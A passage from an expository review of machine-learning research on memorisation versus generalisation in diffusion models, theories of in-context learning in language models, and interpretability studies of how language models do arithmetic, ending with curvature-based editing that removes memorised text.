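The patch formula does far worse here than in Kamb and Ganguli's own tests. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the networks, the number of generating steps and the averaging method all differ, but the formula's accuracy clearly depends on the network. None of the formulas is nearly as accurate as the second network on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, so all of them miss something that training reliably produces.

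The two groups disagree more about where the windows come from than about recombination. The improved formula still builds each pixel from the corresponding pixels of training images. The Wiener filter is a bigger problem for the mosaic account, because it uses averages over the whole dataset rather than patches, yet predicts the U-Net's output better than the patch formula does. Some of this advantage may come from the measure, since a blurred image can score well by getting the large light and dark areas right.

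In the abstract of their revised version, Lukoianov and colleagues say that the main role of a network's architecture is to capture the locality already in the data. They acknowledge that they studied fairly simple networks and that their method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels and assumes the same windows for every image.

### Smooth functions first, copies later

A linear filter uses the same components for every image. Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues proposed in 2023 that trained networks are more flexible, removing noise with a small set of smooth patterns that they adapt to the contours of each image. In their best-known experiment, they trained two networks on sets of faces with no images in common. Each network reproduced its own training images when it had only a few, but with enough training images, the two networks turned the same noise into almost the same new face.

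Neither network had memorised that face by the counterfactual definition, since a completely different training set led to the same face. The face could still be a mosaic of training patches, because two large sets of centred faces contain many nearly identical patches. But the experiment shows that the particular training images hardly matter once there are enough of them.

To find out when copying begins, Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on grey 32 × 32 versions of CelebA faces, with training sets of 128 to 32,768 images. At intervals they generated 10,000 images, and counted one as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With a network of 4 million weights, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying started after roughly 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000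 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. Stopping training after quality levels off but before copying starts therefore gives good images and no copies. By the same arithmetic, with fewer than about 330 training images, copying would start before image quality levelled off.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether repetition explains the delay, since a network trained on a small set usually sees each image more often in the same number of steps. They used the entire training set for every update, so that after any given number of steps each network had processed each of its images equally often. The delay was still proportional to the size of the set. They attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. The function that returns exact copies is jagged when there is little noise, because it has to jump from one training image to the next, while the function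 that describes faces in general is smooth. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and more training images make the jagged part slower to learn.

Wider networks reached both stages sooner. Each network can copy only a limited number of images, and if the training set is larger than that, it shouldn't copy however long it trains. With a smaller training set, the network avoids copying only if training stops in time. The networks generalise before they memorise, which is the reverse of grokking. The language models of Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott followed the same order, learning an invented grammar before they memorised its sentences.

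These results also limit what the patch theory can explain. Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Nets learned to copy whole faces, so a convolutional design does not by itself force a network to build mosaics. For networks whose windows can cover the entire image, building mosaics is at most a stage of training, and something other than the design must keep them at that stage.

As the training set grows, diffusion models pass through an intermediate stage between copying training images and generating new ones. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained diffusion models on sets of increasing size and sorted their images into three groups. Memorised images lie close to a training image. "Spurious" images don't, but the model produces them repeatedly, as if they were stored. Generalised images lie far from both the training images and the model's other output. Memorised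 images became rarer as the training set grew, and spurious ones appeared briefly before generalised images became dominant. Larger networks needed larger training sets to make this change, which fits the idea that a network's storage capacity is limited.

A toy version of Pham's experiment used points on a circle instead of images. A model trained on 2 points reproduced them. With 9, it also produced points in a few places where there was no training point, and with 1,000 it could produce points all around the circle. The spurious images may be blends of several stored ones, as in older memory networks, where stored patterns interfere with one another. If so, they are a form of recombination caused by an overfull memory.

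### Nested rules and missing examples

A patch mosaic guarantees only that neighbouring pieces fit together. A face also needs two eyes and a mouth in the right arrangement, and each eye needs its own parts. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) uses the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar with nested rules, to study how diffusion models learn such structure. Because researchers write the rules, they can check exactly which ones a generated string breaks, which is impossible with photographs.

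A small version of the grammar has eight symbols at each level. Each symbol can turn into any of four pairs of symbols from the level below, chosen at random when the grammar is set up, and no two symbols share a pair. After four levels, one symbol at the top has become a string of 16 at the bottom, and the network sees only these strings. The grammar has 32 rules per level and 128 in total, but each top symbol can produce 4¹⁵ strings, about a billion. Storing them all is therefore impractical, but a network that learned the 128 rules could produce every one.

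The higher rules are harder to learn because the symbols they apply to are hidden. A bottom rule shows up as a pair of visible symbols. A rule one level higher joins two hidden symbols. Each of these can appear as four pairs, so the rule shows up as 16 strings of four symbols. At the next level, each hidden symbol has 64 possible forms, and a single rule shows up as 4,096 strings of eight. Each of these strings is rare, so a small training set contains little evidence that they belong together.

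A network can reduce this problem by learning from the bottom up. Two pairs that keep appearing in the same surroundings probably stand for the same hidden symbol, and once the network treats them as equivalent, the 16 strings become one. The same kind of substitution lets networks answer questions about new combinations of facts. Favero shows that the number of examples needed therefore grows only polynomially with the size of each data item. For instance, if each extra level required four times as many examples and doubled the length of the strings, the number of examples would grow with the square of the length, far more slowly than the number of possible strings grows.

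A generator trained on too few examples should get the small parts right and the whole wrong. Suppose it has learned only the bottom rules and strings together allowed pairs at random. Only 32 of the 64 possible pairs are allowed at each level, so each of the seven joins higher up is correct with probability 1/2, and one string in 128 obeys the whole grammar. If it has also learned the second level, only three joins are left to chance and one string in eight is correct. These calculations assume an idealised generator, but the thesis also reports evidence from real data. The theory predicts an abrupt change during the generating process, and Favero found it in both image and text models.

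Trousers with three legs fit this account as well as they fit the patch theory, but the remedies differ. If the windows are too small, more pictures of clothes will only add patches to choose from, and the extra legs should remain until the windows grow. If the network hasn't yet learned that trousers have two legs, more pictures should be enough. One could test this by training the same convolutional network on larger and larger sets of clothes pictures, and each time measuring its windows and counting how many of the trousers it generates have extra legs.

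## Where does the ability to learn a new task from a prompt come from?

Language models can often do a new task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, given the prompt "lamp: PMAL, bird: DRIB, stone: ENOTS, cloud:", a capable model continues with "DUOLC", although the prompt contains no instruction to reverse each word and capitalise it. This ability is puzzling because models are trained only to predict the next token, and ordinary text contains few lists like this one.

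There are four main explanations. The model may have seen reversed, capitalised text in training and recognise the task. It may have learned reversing and capitalising from different texts and combine them here. It may be continuing a pattern, as it would in any repetitive text. Or training may have given it a general method for working out rules from examples, including rules it has never seen.

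### Why models use their context at all

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that some in-context learning is unavoidable. A language model's training loss has one term for each position ℓ in the text:

loss = −Σ log p(token ℓ | all tokens before it).

Each term in the loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the true ones given all the preceding tokens. If the statistics of the text don't drift from beginning to end, extra context can't make the next token harder to predict on average, and usually makes prediction easier. A model that minimises the loss must therefore predict later tokens better than earlier ones wherever the context is informative. Riechers and colleagues call this improvement in-context learning, and the argument holds for any type of network.

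One of their examples is a bag of coins with different biases, where each training sequence records many flips of a single coin. The model can store which coins are in the bag in its weights, but it has to infer which one produced a sequence from the earlier flips. With many coins, the extra loss from not knowing the coin is about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ flips. Small transformers followed the predicted curves closely. If every sequence came from the same coin, the model would have nothing to learn from its context.

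Riechers and colleagues limit the argument to prompts of the same kind as the training text. The argument also can't distinguish between the four explanations, because a model with a fixed list of coins and a model that can estimate any bias would both improve with more flips.

### Recognising a task from training

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the model infers which kind of text it is reading. A biography, for example, often goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model can predict the next word better once it has inferred this pattern from earlier sentences. The paper's example prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". No biography looks like this prompt, but each example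 in the prompt goes from a name to a nationality, as biographies often do.

On this account, the model's answer is a weighted average over the tasks it knows from training:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt).

Suppose a rival task starts out 1,000 times as probable as the right one, but each example in the prompt is 10 times as probable under the right task. After three examples the two tasks are equally probable, and after six the right one is ahead by 1,000 to 1. The examples only help the model select a task it has already learned.

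The proof is difficult because prompts are unlike training text. A prompt might follow "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi", where a biography would continue with an occupation. Xie and colleagues show that selection still works with enough examples, provided each example gives more information about the task than these odd transitions destroy. They also trained small networks on an artificial language in which each document followed a hidden pattern. Both transformers and an older type of network learned from prompts, and they did better with more and longer examples. Larger networks did better even when their training loss was no lower, which the theory doesn't explain because it deals only with the training data.

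*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning and describes several later ones. Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's task belongs to the family of tasks that produced the training text. Their account can therefore explain how a model turns "cloud" into "DUOLC" only if reversing and capitalising together was already one of those tasks.

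### Building the task from familiar operations

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, replace the fixed list of tasks with all the tasks that a set of reusable operations can express. They model text as the output of a grammar whose rules work like steps in a small program, such as naming a country, looking up its capital and repeating this for other countries. A task's description length, D, is the number of steps needed to write it in this grammar, so reversing a word and capitalising it might take two. R is how much longer the description gets when the grammar repeats the task on n different inputs instead of one.

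Their main theorem concerns a series of n prompts for the same task, the first with no examples, the next with one, and so on up to n − 1. The expected total number of wrong answers is at most a constant times R + D. If the constant were 4, R were 1 and D were 2, the model would be expected to make at most 12 mistakes, however long the series. That is an average error of at most 10% over 120 prompts and 1% over 1,200. Simple tasks should therefore need fewer examples than complicated ones.

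The proof compares explanations of the prompt. "PMAL" could follow "lamp" by chance, and "DRIB" could follow "bird" by chance, but the whole list is far more probable under a grammar that often applies one short recipe to different words. A model that has learned this grammar will predict that the recipe continues. Each wrong answer also provides information about the recipe, so the model can make only a few errors if the recipe is short.

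The theorem needs strong assumptions. The training text must come from a grammar of this kind, and the grammar must be able to repeat an operation without a long description. Natural language can do this, for instance in lists, but ordinary context-free grammars, a standard simple model of sentence structure, can't. Every possible string must have some small probability. The predictor must also match the training distribution perfectly, which would take unlimited data and capacity, so the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent will find such a predictor.

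To test that, Hahn and Goyal invented a world with 30 objects and 10 random functions, each of which turns one object into another. They produced four kinds of text about this world, trained transformers with 14 to 85 million weights on it, and then tested the models with prompts.

| Training text | Results of the largest models |
|---|---|
| Documents from five fixed generators, adapted from Xie and colleagues | Failed on the test tasks |
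| Lists of inputs and outputs for one function at a time | Could apply a single function, but nothing more complex |
| Documents from a new generator each time | Better than chance on some tasks that involve several functions |
| Output of varied small programs | Nearly perfect on the simplest tasks, better than chance on every group |

The failure of the five generators isn't strong evidence against selection, because a model trained on them has probably never seen the test tasks and so can't select them. The lists are more informative. Although they looked exactly like prompts, models trained on them learned only the one kind of task the lists contained, while models trained on the programs learned many kinds. In-context learning became impossible when Hahn and Goyal removed either the programs' loops or the step that introduces a new object through its relation to an earlier one. Removing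 "if" statements did no noticeable harm. The programs repeat their structure within a document much more than real text does, which may make in-context learning easier than it is in natural language.

### Continuing a pattern

Real documents contain some repetition, which a simple circuit can exploit. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier, the head makes "Dursley" more probable after the next "Mr". Riechers and colleagues use a toy dataset to show why this is useful. Half the texts are about Mr Dursley and half about Mr Wonka, so the model has to guess the surname the first time it appears in a text but can copy it after that.

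Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that language models learn in context using induction heads. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes their evidence as the heads and the ability appearing at the same time in training, which is only a correlation. In the Dursley and Wonka experiment, a network without attention heads showed the same sudden improvement. An induction head that copies literally also can't produce "DUOLC", which isn't in the prompt, although it could supply the comma and the colon.

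Matching tokens by role could be more useful than matching identical tokens. In one of Hahn and Goyal's models, heads in the top layer attended to earlier tokens with the same role in the pattern, even if the tokens themselves differed. Forcing these heads to attend only to such tokens made the model more accurate on short prompts.

Chen and colleagues tested whether in-context learning depends on a loose kind of repetition, in which two phrases in the same passage follow the same template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". They call such phrases parallel. To find them, they trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for one step on an earlier phrase and checked whether this improved its prediction of the end of a later one. They then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the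 altered text.

The models then attempted nine simple tasks from prompts, such as turning "fly" into "flew". Their advantage over guessing shrank by 51.1% on average. When Chen and colleagues damaged the same number of randomly chosen tokens, it shrank by only 1.5%. Other versions of the experiment show which kind of repetition matters:

- When they left exact repeats alone and damaged only the other parallel phrases, the advantage still shrank by 37.9%. It shrank by 81.8% on the task of copying the input, although the text still contained all its exact repeats.
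- When they damaged words that depend on distant context but aren't part of parallel phrases, the advantage shrank by 17.5%.

The models could still learn the tasks about equally well when trained further on 128 examples, so the damage affected their use of the prompt more than their underlying skills.

These results suggest that in-context learning depends on more than literal copying. But the models could already learn in context before the experiment, and they learned from the random tokens that patterns often break. The experiment therefore shows that damaged patterns weaken the ability, but not that intact patterns create it. The largest model, with 1.6 billion weights, also kept more of its advantage than the smaller ones, falling from 38.7 to 24.0 percentage points. The result fits recombination as well as copying, because a parallel phrase repeats one operation on different words,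 as Hahn and Goyal's theorem requires.

### Solving tasks outside the training set

A model might also learn a general procedure for fitting a rule to examples. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a problem where a selector's answers can be calculated exactly. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. An input is a list of eight numbers, and the answer is their weighted sum plus random noise. A prompt gives up to 16 examples of one task, and the model predicts the answer for each new input.

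If training includes only M tasks, the lowest possible training loss belongs to a selector that averages over those M lists of weights. It gives list wᵢ a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where xⱼ and yⱼ are the examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the same kind of average that a perfectly trained image generator computes over its training images. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard method that calculates the weights directly from the examples and keeps them small. It is the best method if any list of weights is possible.

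A version with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the only training tasks are "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and the prompt contains two examples, 1 becoming 3 and 2 becoming 6, followed by a new input, 4. With the experiment's noise variance of 0.25, the selector chooses "multiply by 2", the closer fit, and predicts 8. Ridge regression estimates a weight of 2.86 and predicts 11.4, close to the correct 12.

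With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the selector and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they did better on new ones than the selector could. The effect of training longer on the same tasks changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, the model became more like the selector, and above it, more like ridge regression, even though the selector would have had a lower training loss.

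Poor memory for the training tasks doesn't fully explain the transformer's success on new ones. Raventós and colleagues built a selector that used deliberately blurred versions of the training tasks, and the transformer still outperformed it on new tasks. The threshold number of training tasks grew slowly with input size, from roughly 2¹⁴ for inputs of 8 numbers to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, while the range of possible tasks grows exponentially. Weight decay lowered the threshold, though the models also performed worse. Making a small model larger raised the threshold, presumably because a larger model has more room to store tasks.

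The experiment is strong evidence that training on a finite list of tasks can produce a procedure that works beyond the list. But all the new tasks were weighted sums too, so it doesn't show that a model can learn a different kind of task from a prompt. Raventós and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text, which makes it hard to say whether language models are above such a threshold.

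### Answers from the weights and answers from the context

A model that can learn from its prompt may still answer from what it learned in training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts in-context learning with in-weights learning, which is learning by adjusting the weights. Suppose a model must label a picture of a rose, and the prompt includes another rose with its label. The model can copy that label or recall the usual one from training. If the two labels agree, either method lowers the loss.

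In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues used small image-labelling tasks to study which training data lead a model to learn from its context and which lead it to store answers in its weights. They found that in-context learning required rare classes and bursty data, in which the same class appears several times close together. It also improved when the labels of the classes varied during training. Burstiness puts the answer in the context, where the model can use it. A model has few chances to store the label of a rare class in its weights, and a changing label makes any stored answer unreliable. A common class with a fixed label favours learning in the weights, particularly if the context contains no other example of it.

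In-context learning can also fade with further training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced this in three settings: predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, linear regression and labelling items. They compared each transformer with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor considers only the tasks in the training set, like the selector of Raventós and colleagues, and the generalising predictor allows for any task of the same kind. With a moderate number of training tasks, the transformers first behaved like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one. ("Memorising" here refers to tasks. In the urn and regression settings, the memorising predictor still needs the prompt to identify which task it faces.)

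Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The generalising predictor is simpler because it doesn't store a list of tasks, so simplicity bias favours it early in training. The memorising predictor fits the training tasks slightly better, and this advantage adds up as training continues, until it outweighs the extra complexity.

Suppose that storing each task adds a penalty of 10 units, and that a list of 1,000 tasks saves 0.01 units per training sequence. The savings then match the penalty after a million sequences. With 2,000 tasks, the penalty doubles, and the list may save only half as much per sequence because 2,000 tasks are already closer to the full range of possible ones. The savings would then take four million sequences to match the penalty. These numbers are invented, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time before the switch grows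 faster than the number of tasks. Their full formula has three adjustable numbers and predicts the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. It describes the models' behaviour but doesn't identify the circuits that produce it.

Among the smaller models that Raventós and colleagues trained, those given few tasks came close to ridge regression and then moved away again. Doubling the number of tasks delayed this turning point by about 39%. With more than about 1,000 tasks, the models kept getting closer for the whole run, even when it lasted two million steps. Raventós and colleagues take this as a sign that training works differently above the threshold they found. On the trade-off account, the switch might still happen above the threshold, but too late for any of the runs to reach it, unless the model lacked the capacity to store the list of tasks.

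### Telling recombination from selection

Selection and recombination are easy to confuse. If a model can select from every combination of known operations, selecting a task amounts to building one. Hahn and Goyal's ideal predictor also uses Bayesian inference, as selection does. The two accounts make different predictions when a task requires a combination that the training text could not have contained: a model that recombines operations should succeed, while one that selects from the tasks it has seen should fail.

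Hahn and Goyal tested this by never using two of their functions in the same training program, then prompting the models with tasks that needed both. Accuracy hardly changed, except on some of the most complex tasks. They also removed every training document that contained a usable prompt, with at least four examples, for any of the test tasks. This removed fewer than 0.02% of documents, and a model trained on the rest had a similar pattern of accuracy. These results are good evidence for recombination, at least in a small artificial world.

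Even the largest model still failed when it had to apply one of these functions to the output of the other and answer directly. When the prompt's examples included the intermediate result before the answer, even the smallest model succeeded. The same contrast between chaining two pieces and using them side by side appears when the model has learned the pieces in its weights. A second theorem by Hahn and Goyal helps explain why writing the intermediate result works. The limit on errors at each step then depends on the complexity of one function, not of both together. The prompt about "cloud" may be a fairly easy case, because a model can capitalise each letter as it reverses the word.

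Hahn and Goyal found the same difficulty in text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, which was worse at applying two operations in a row unless it wrote the intermediate string first. Their prompts used random strings of ten letters and operations such as reversing the string or swapping its first and last letters. There are more than 10¹⁴ such strings, so the model had almost certainly not seen the ones in the test. But the result doesn't distinguish recombination from selection, because the training data may have included the same operations applied together to other strings.

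*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (Lee, Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a model is composing. Each training sequence gave examples of aˣ, then of bˣ, and then of b raised to the power aˣ, all modulo 59. The numbers a and b changed from one sequence to the next, and a fifth of the possible pairs never appeared in training. For example, with a smaller modulus of 7 and a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2, the combined answer is 5⁹, which leaves a remainder of 6. Chaining the two smaller tasks gives 4 instead, because 3² leaves 2, and using that 2 as the exponent gives 5², which leaves 4. The model therefore has to work out a and b from the examples and use them in a new calculation.

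The models could do the combined task for pairs missing from training before they had seen any example of it. From the first question on, they made fewer errors than comparison models trained without the smaller tasks in the same sequence, even though the comparison models' prompts contained only examples of the combined task.

Lee and colleagues then gave the models examples of aˣ and bˣ for one pair of numbers, followed by combined questions for a different pair. A model that learns the combined task directly from combined examples should recover after a few of them, while a model that relies on composition should keep failing. Models whose training sequences had ended with four or eight combined questions kept failing. A model trained with 16 began to improve slightly after the first combined example, so it was also learning the task directly. Consistent with this, the intermediate values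 needed for composition became gradually harder to read from the models' internal activity as the number of combined questions in the training sequences increased.

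## What do the circuits inside language models look like?

Researchers often can't tell from a language model's outputs whether it recalled an answer, recombined fragments or applied a rule, so they also trace the computation inside the model. Arithmetic is convenient to study because they always know the right answer and can record how any part of the model responds to every problem of a certain size. In the studies below, the models answer sums without writing out any steps. They could do this by storing every answer or by using a general method like the one small networks learn for modular addition.

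### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the four basic operations in four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights and no extra training in arithmetic. They ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with its output on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and checked how the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network, which process each position separately, then work out the answer at that position. When the researchers kept only this circuit and replaced all other activity with its average, the score for the correct answer stayed at 96% of the full model's.

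About 200 neurons in each of these layers (1.5% of them) were enough for good performance, and most respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. An automated search matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns that the researchers had defined by hand.

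Several neurons of this kind can together produce 158, though none can alone. Suppose one makes every answer from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for every answer that ends in 8, and a third for every answer from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a combination a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorisation and an algorithm. The neuron for 150 to 180 is closer to a fragment that many problems share. It doesn't store individual cases, because about 26,000 subtractions with whole numbers up to 1,000 have an answer in that range. It isn't a general circuit for subtraction either, because it doesn't distinguish 158 from 159.

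To check that the model relies on these patterns, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy, which started at about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern and by less on other problems. The model still got many answers right because several types of neuron support each answer. Some of its mistakes seem to come from weak support. Problems it got wrong matched more of these neurons than problems it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

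The heuristics formed gradually in Pythia 6.9B, a model with public training checkpoints. The earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic came after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, and switching off the relevant neurons already hurt accuracy badly. In grokking, a new mechanism replaces an older one. There was no sign of this in Pythia, though the model could have relied on stored answers before step 23,000.

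### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more orderly structure in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A model's internal activity for a number a is close to a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each number therefore has a place on a line and on four circles, which together form a kind of helix. As in modular addition, adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the circles give:

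| Numbers per full turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

As in modular addition, a single circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100 but 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10, which makes the last digit much easier to get right. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, but the line separates them.

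To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the internal activity for that number with what the formula predicts for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for inserting the model's real activity. Replacing the activity with a standard summary of it, based on the nine directions along which it varies most, raised the logit by only 6.1. The helix did worse than this summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

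In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, though they suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the modular-addition circuit. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they accept that the angle method may be only one of several that a model uses.

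The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron could use the circle of 100 to compute cos(2π(s − 95)/100), where s is the sum. This wave is above 0.95 only when s is within about 5 of 95, so a neuron that fires above that level responds to sums from 90 to 100. A researcher who plotted its activity would see what looks like a heuristic for a range of answers. A neuron that used the circle of 10 in the same way would look like a heuristic for the last digit. The heuristics could therefore be parts of a more general calculation, although Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features explain only some of what they found.

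A transformer can also learn a more dependable method. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) verified the complete algorithm that a transformer uses to add whole numbers, including how it handles rare cases. So the transformer design doesn't by itself force a model to rely on unreliable heuristics.

### One sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku

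*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, computes 36 + 59. Neurons in such a model often have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a replacement for its feed-forward layers that is easier to interpret. The replacement has 30 million "features", few of which are active at once, and many of them respond to a recognisable pattern. The researchers then graphed how the active features affect one another and the answer.

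The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 activates another for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates one for sums that end in 5. The model then combines "near 92" with "ends in 5" to get 95. The estimate was off by three, but this method gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by no more than four.

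The "6 + 9" feature is an entry in a memorised table. A table of one-digit sums needs at most 100 entries, while a table of all sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 would need 10,000.

A network might need such a table because a typical neuron can't detect directly from two numbers that their sum is, for example, 5. The neuron adds up a contribution from each input and fires if the total passes a threshold. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the four contributions add up to more than twice the threshold. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so the neuron must also fire for at least one of them, although neither equals 5. But one layer of neurons can detect individual pairs, and a later layer can group the pairs that have the same sum.

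When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that prompt showed the same features as before, so a model's explanation of its method isn't good evidence about its circuits.

The "6 + 9" feature also turned up in texts with no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. In (4 + 5) × 3, features for "4 + 5" supplied 9 as an intermediate result, and the model correctly answered 27. The model can use the same fragment in very different settings, as the recombination account predicts. It had probably seen many similar citations in training, though, so the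 citation example doesn't show that it can use the fragment in a wholly unfamiliar setting.

All three studies found something between a full table of answers and a single rule. The ranges and last digits are fragments that apply to many sums, the one-digit table is memorised, and the circles give the numbers a general structure. This fits the finding that documents that show a method have more influence on a model's arithmetic than documents that contain the answer.

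### What tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even these graphs capture only a small part of the computation. The replacement doesn't match the original model exactly, so the researchers make up the difference with "error nodes", which they can't interpret. They also take the model's attention as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another without explaining why the model attended to the earlier word.

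The researchers test their explanations by suppressing or replacing features in the original model. This can show that a circuit contributes to an answer, but not that it is the only one that does. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activates features for Texas, then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. But the graph also contains a shortcut alongside this two-step path. The two-step path resembles what Wang, Yue and colleagues found in small transformers that had learned to chain facts. The shortcut is also consistent with a model that had memorised the association.

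Arithmetic circuits have the same ambiguity. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a study of small transformers in which some networks learned modular addition by a different method, the "pizza" algorithm. They also expect different methods in models that split numbers into single digits, and possibly in models of other sizes. The three studies cover models released between 2021 and 2024, so newer models may have different circuits.

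### Removing the memorising weights

Circuit tracing starts from a particular task or prompt. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead tried to separate the weights a model uses to recite text from those it uses more generally. They used curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

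A direction that stores one text has high curvature for that text, because a small change along it disrupts the model's recitation, but it has little effect on other texts. Suppose its curvature is 50 for one text in 1,000 and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.05. A direction used for every text might have a curvature of 1 for each, and so an average of 1. Memorising directions are therefore flatter than shared ones when curvature is averaged over many texts.

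To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues wrote each weight matrix W as a sum,

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ,

where vⱼ is a pattern in the layer's input, uᵢ is a pattern in its output, and Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The average curvature of each term is approximately λᵢμⱼ. Here μⱼ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs in ordinary text, and λᵢ measures how strongly the loss responds to the output pattern. In OLMo 2 7B, they edited three of the 32 layers, keeping the terms with the most curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the other terms to zero. The calculation didn't require a list of memorised texts, though they used such texts to choose which layers to edit.

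| Ability | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem, three towns have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and worked out the three numbers correctly, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on the most common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the rarest kinds, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78%.

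They also tested an image classifier after giving 10% of its training images random labels. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards it gave the random label for only 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, although it had never trained on those true labels. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This is strong evidence that a network can store an exception in weights partly separate from those it uses for the general pattern. Apparently the general circuit could already classify most of these images correctly, but the stored labels overrode it.

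The separation is less clean in language models. The edit raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from 19.0 to 22.8 on ordinary text, so it also removed something useful. A simpler edit, which ignores curvature and removes the weakest components of the weights, did about as well in the 7-billion-weight model, though not in a smaller one. Merullo and colleagues expect that some memories would return with further training.

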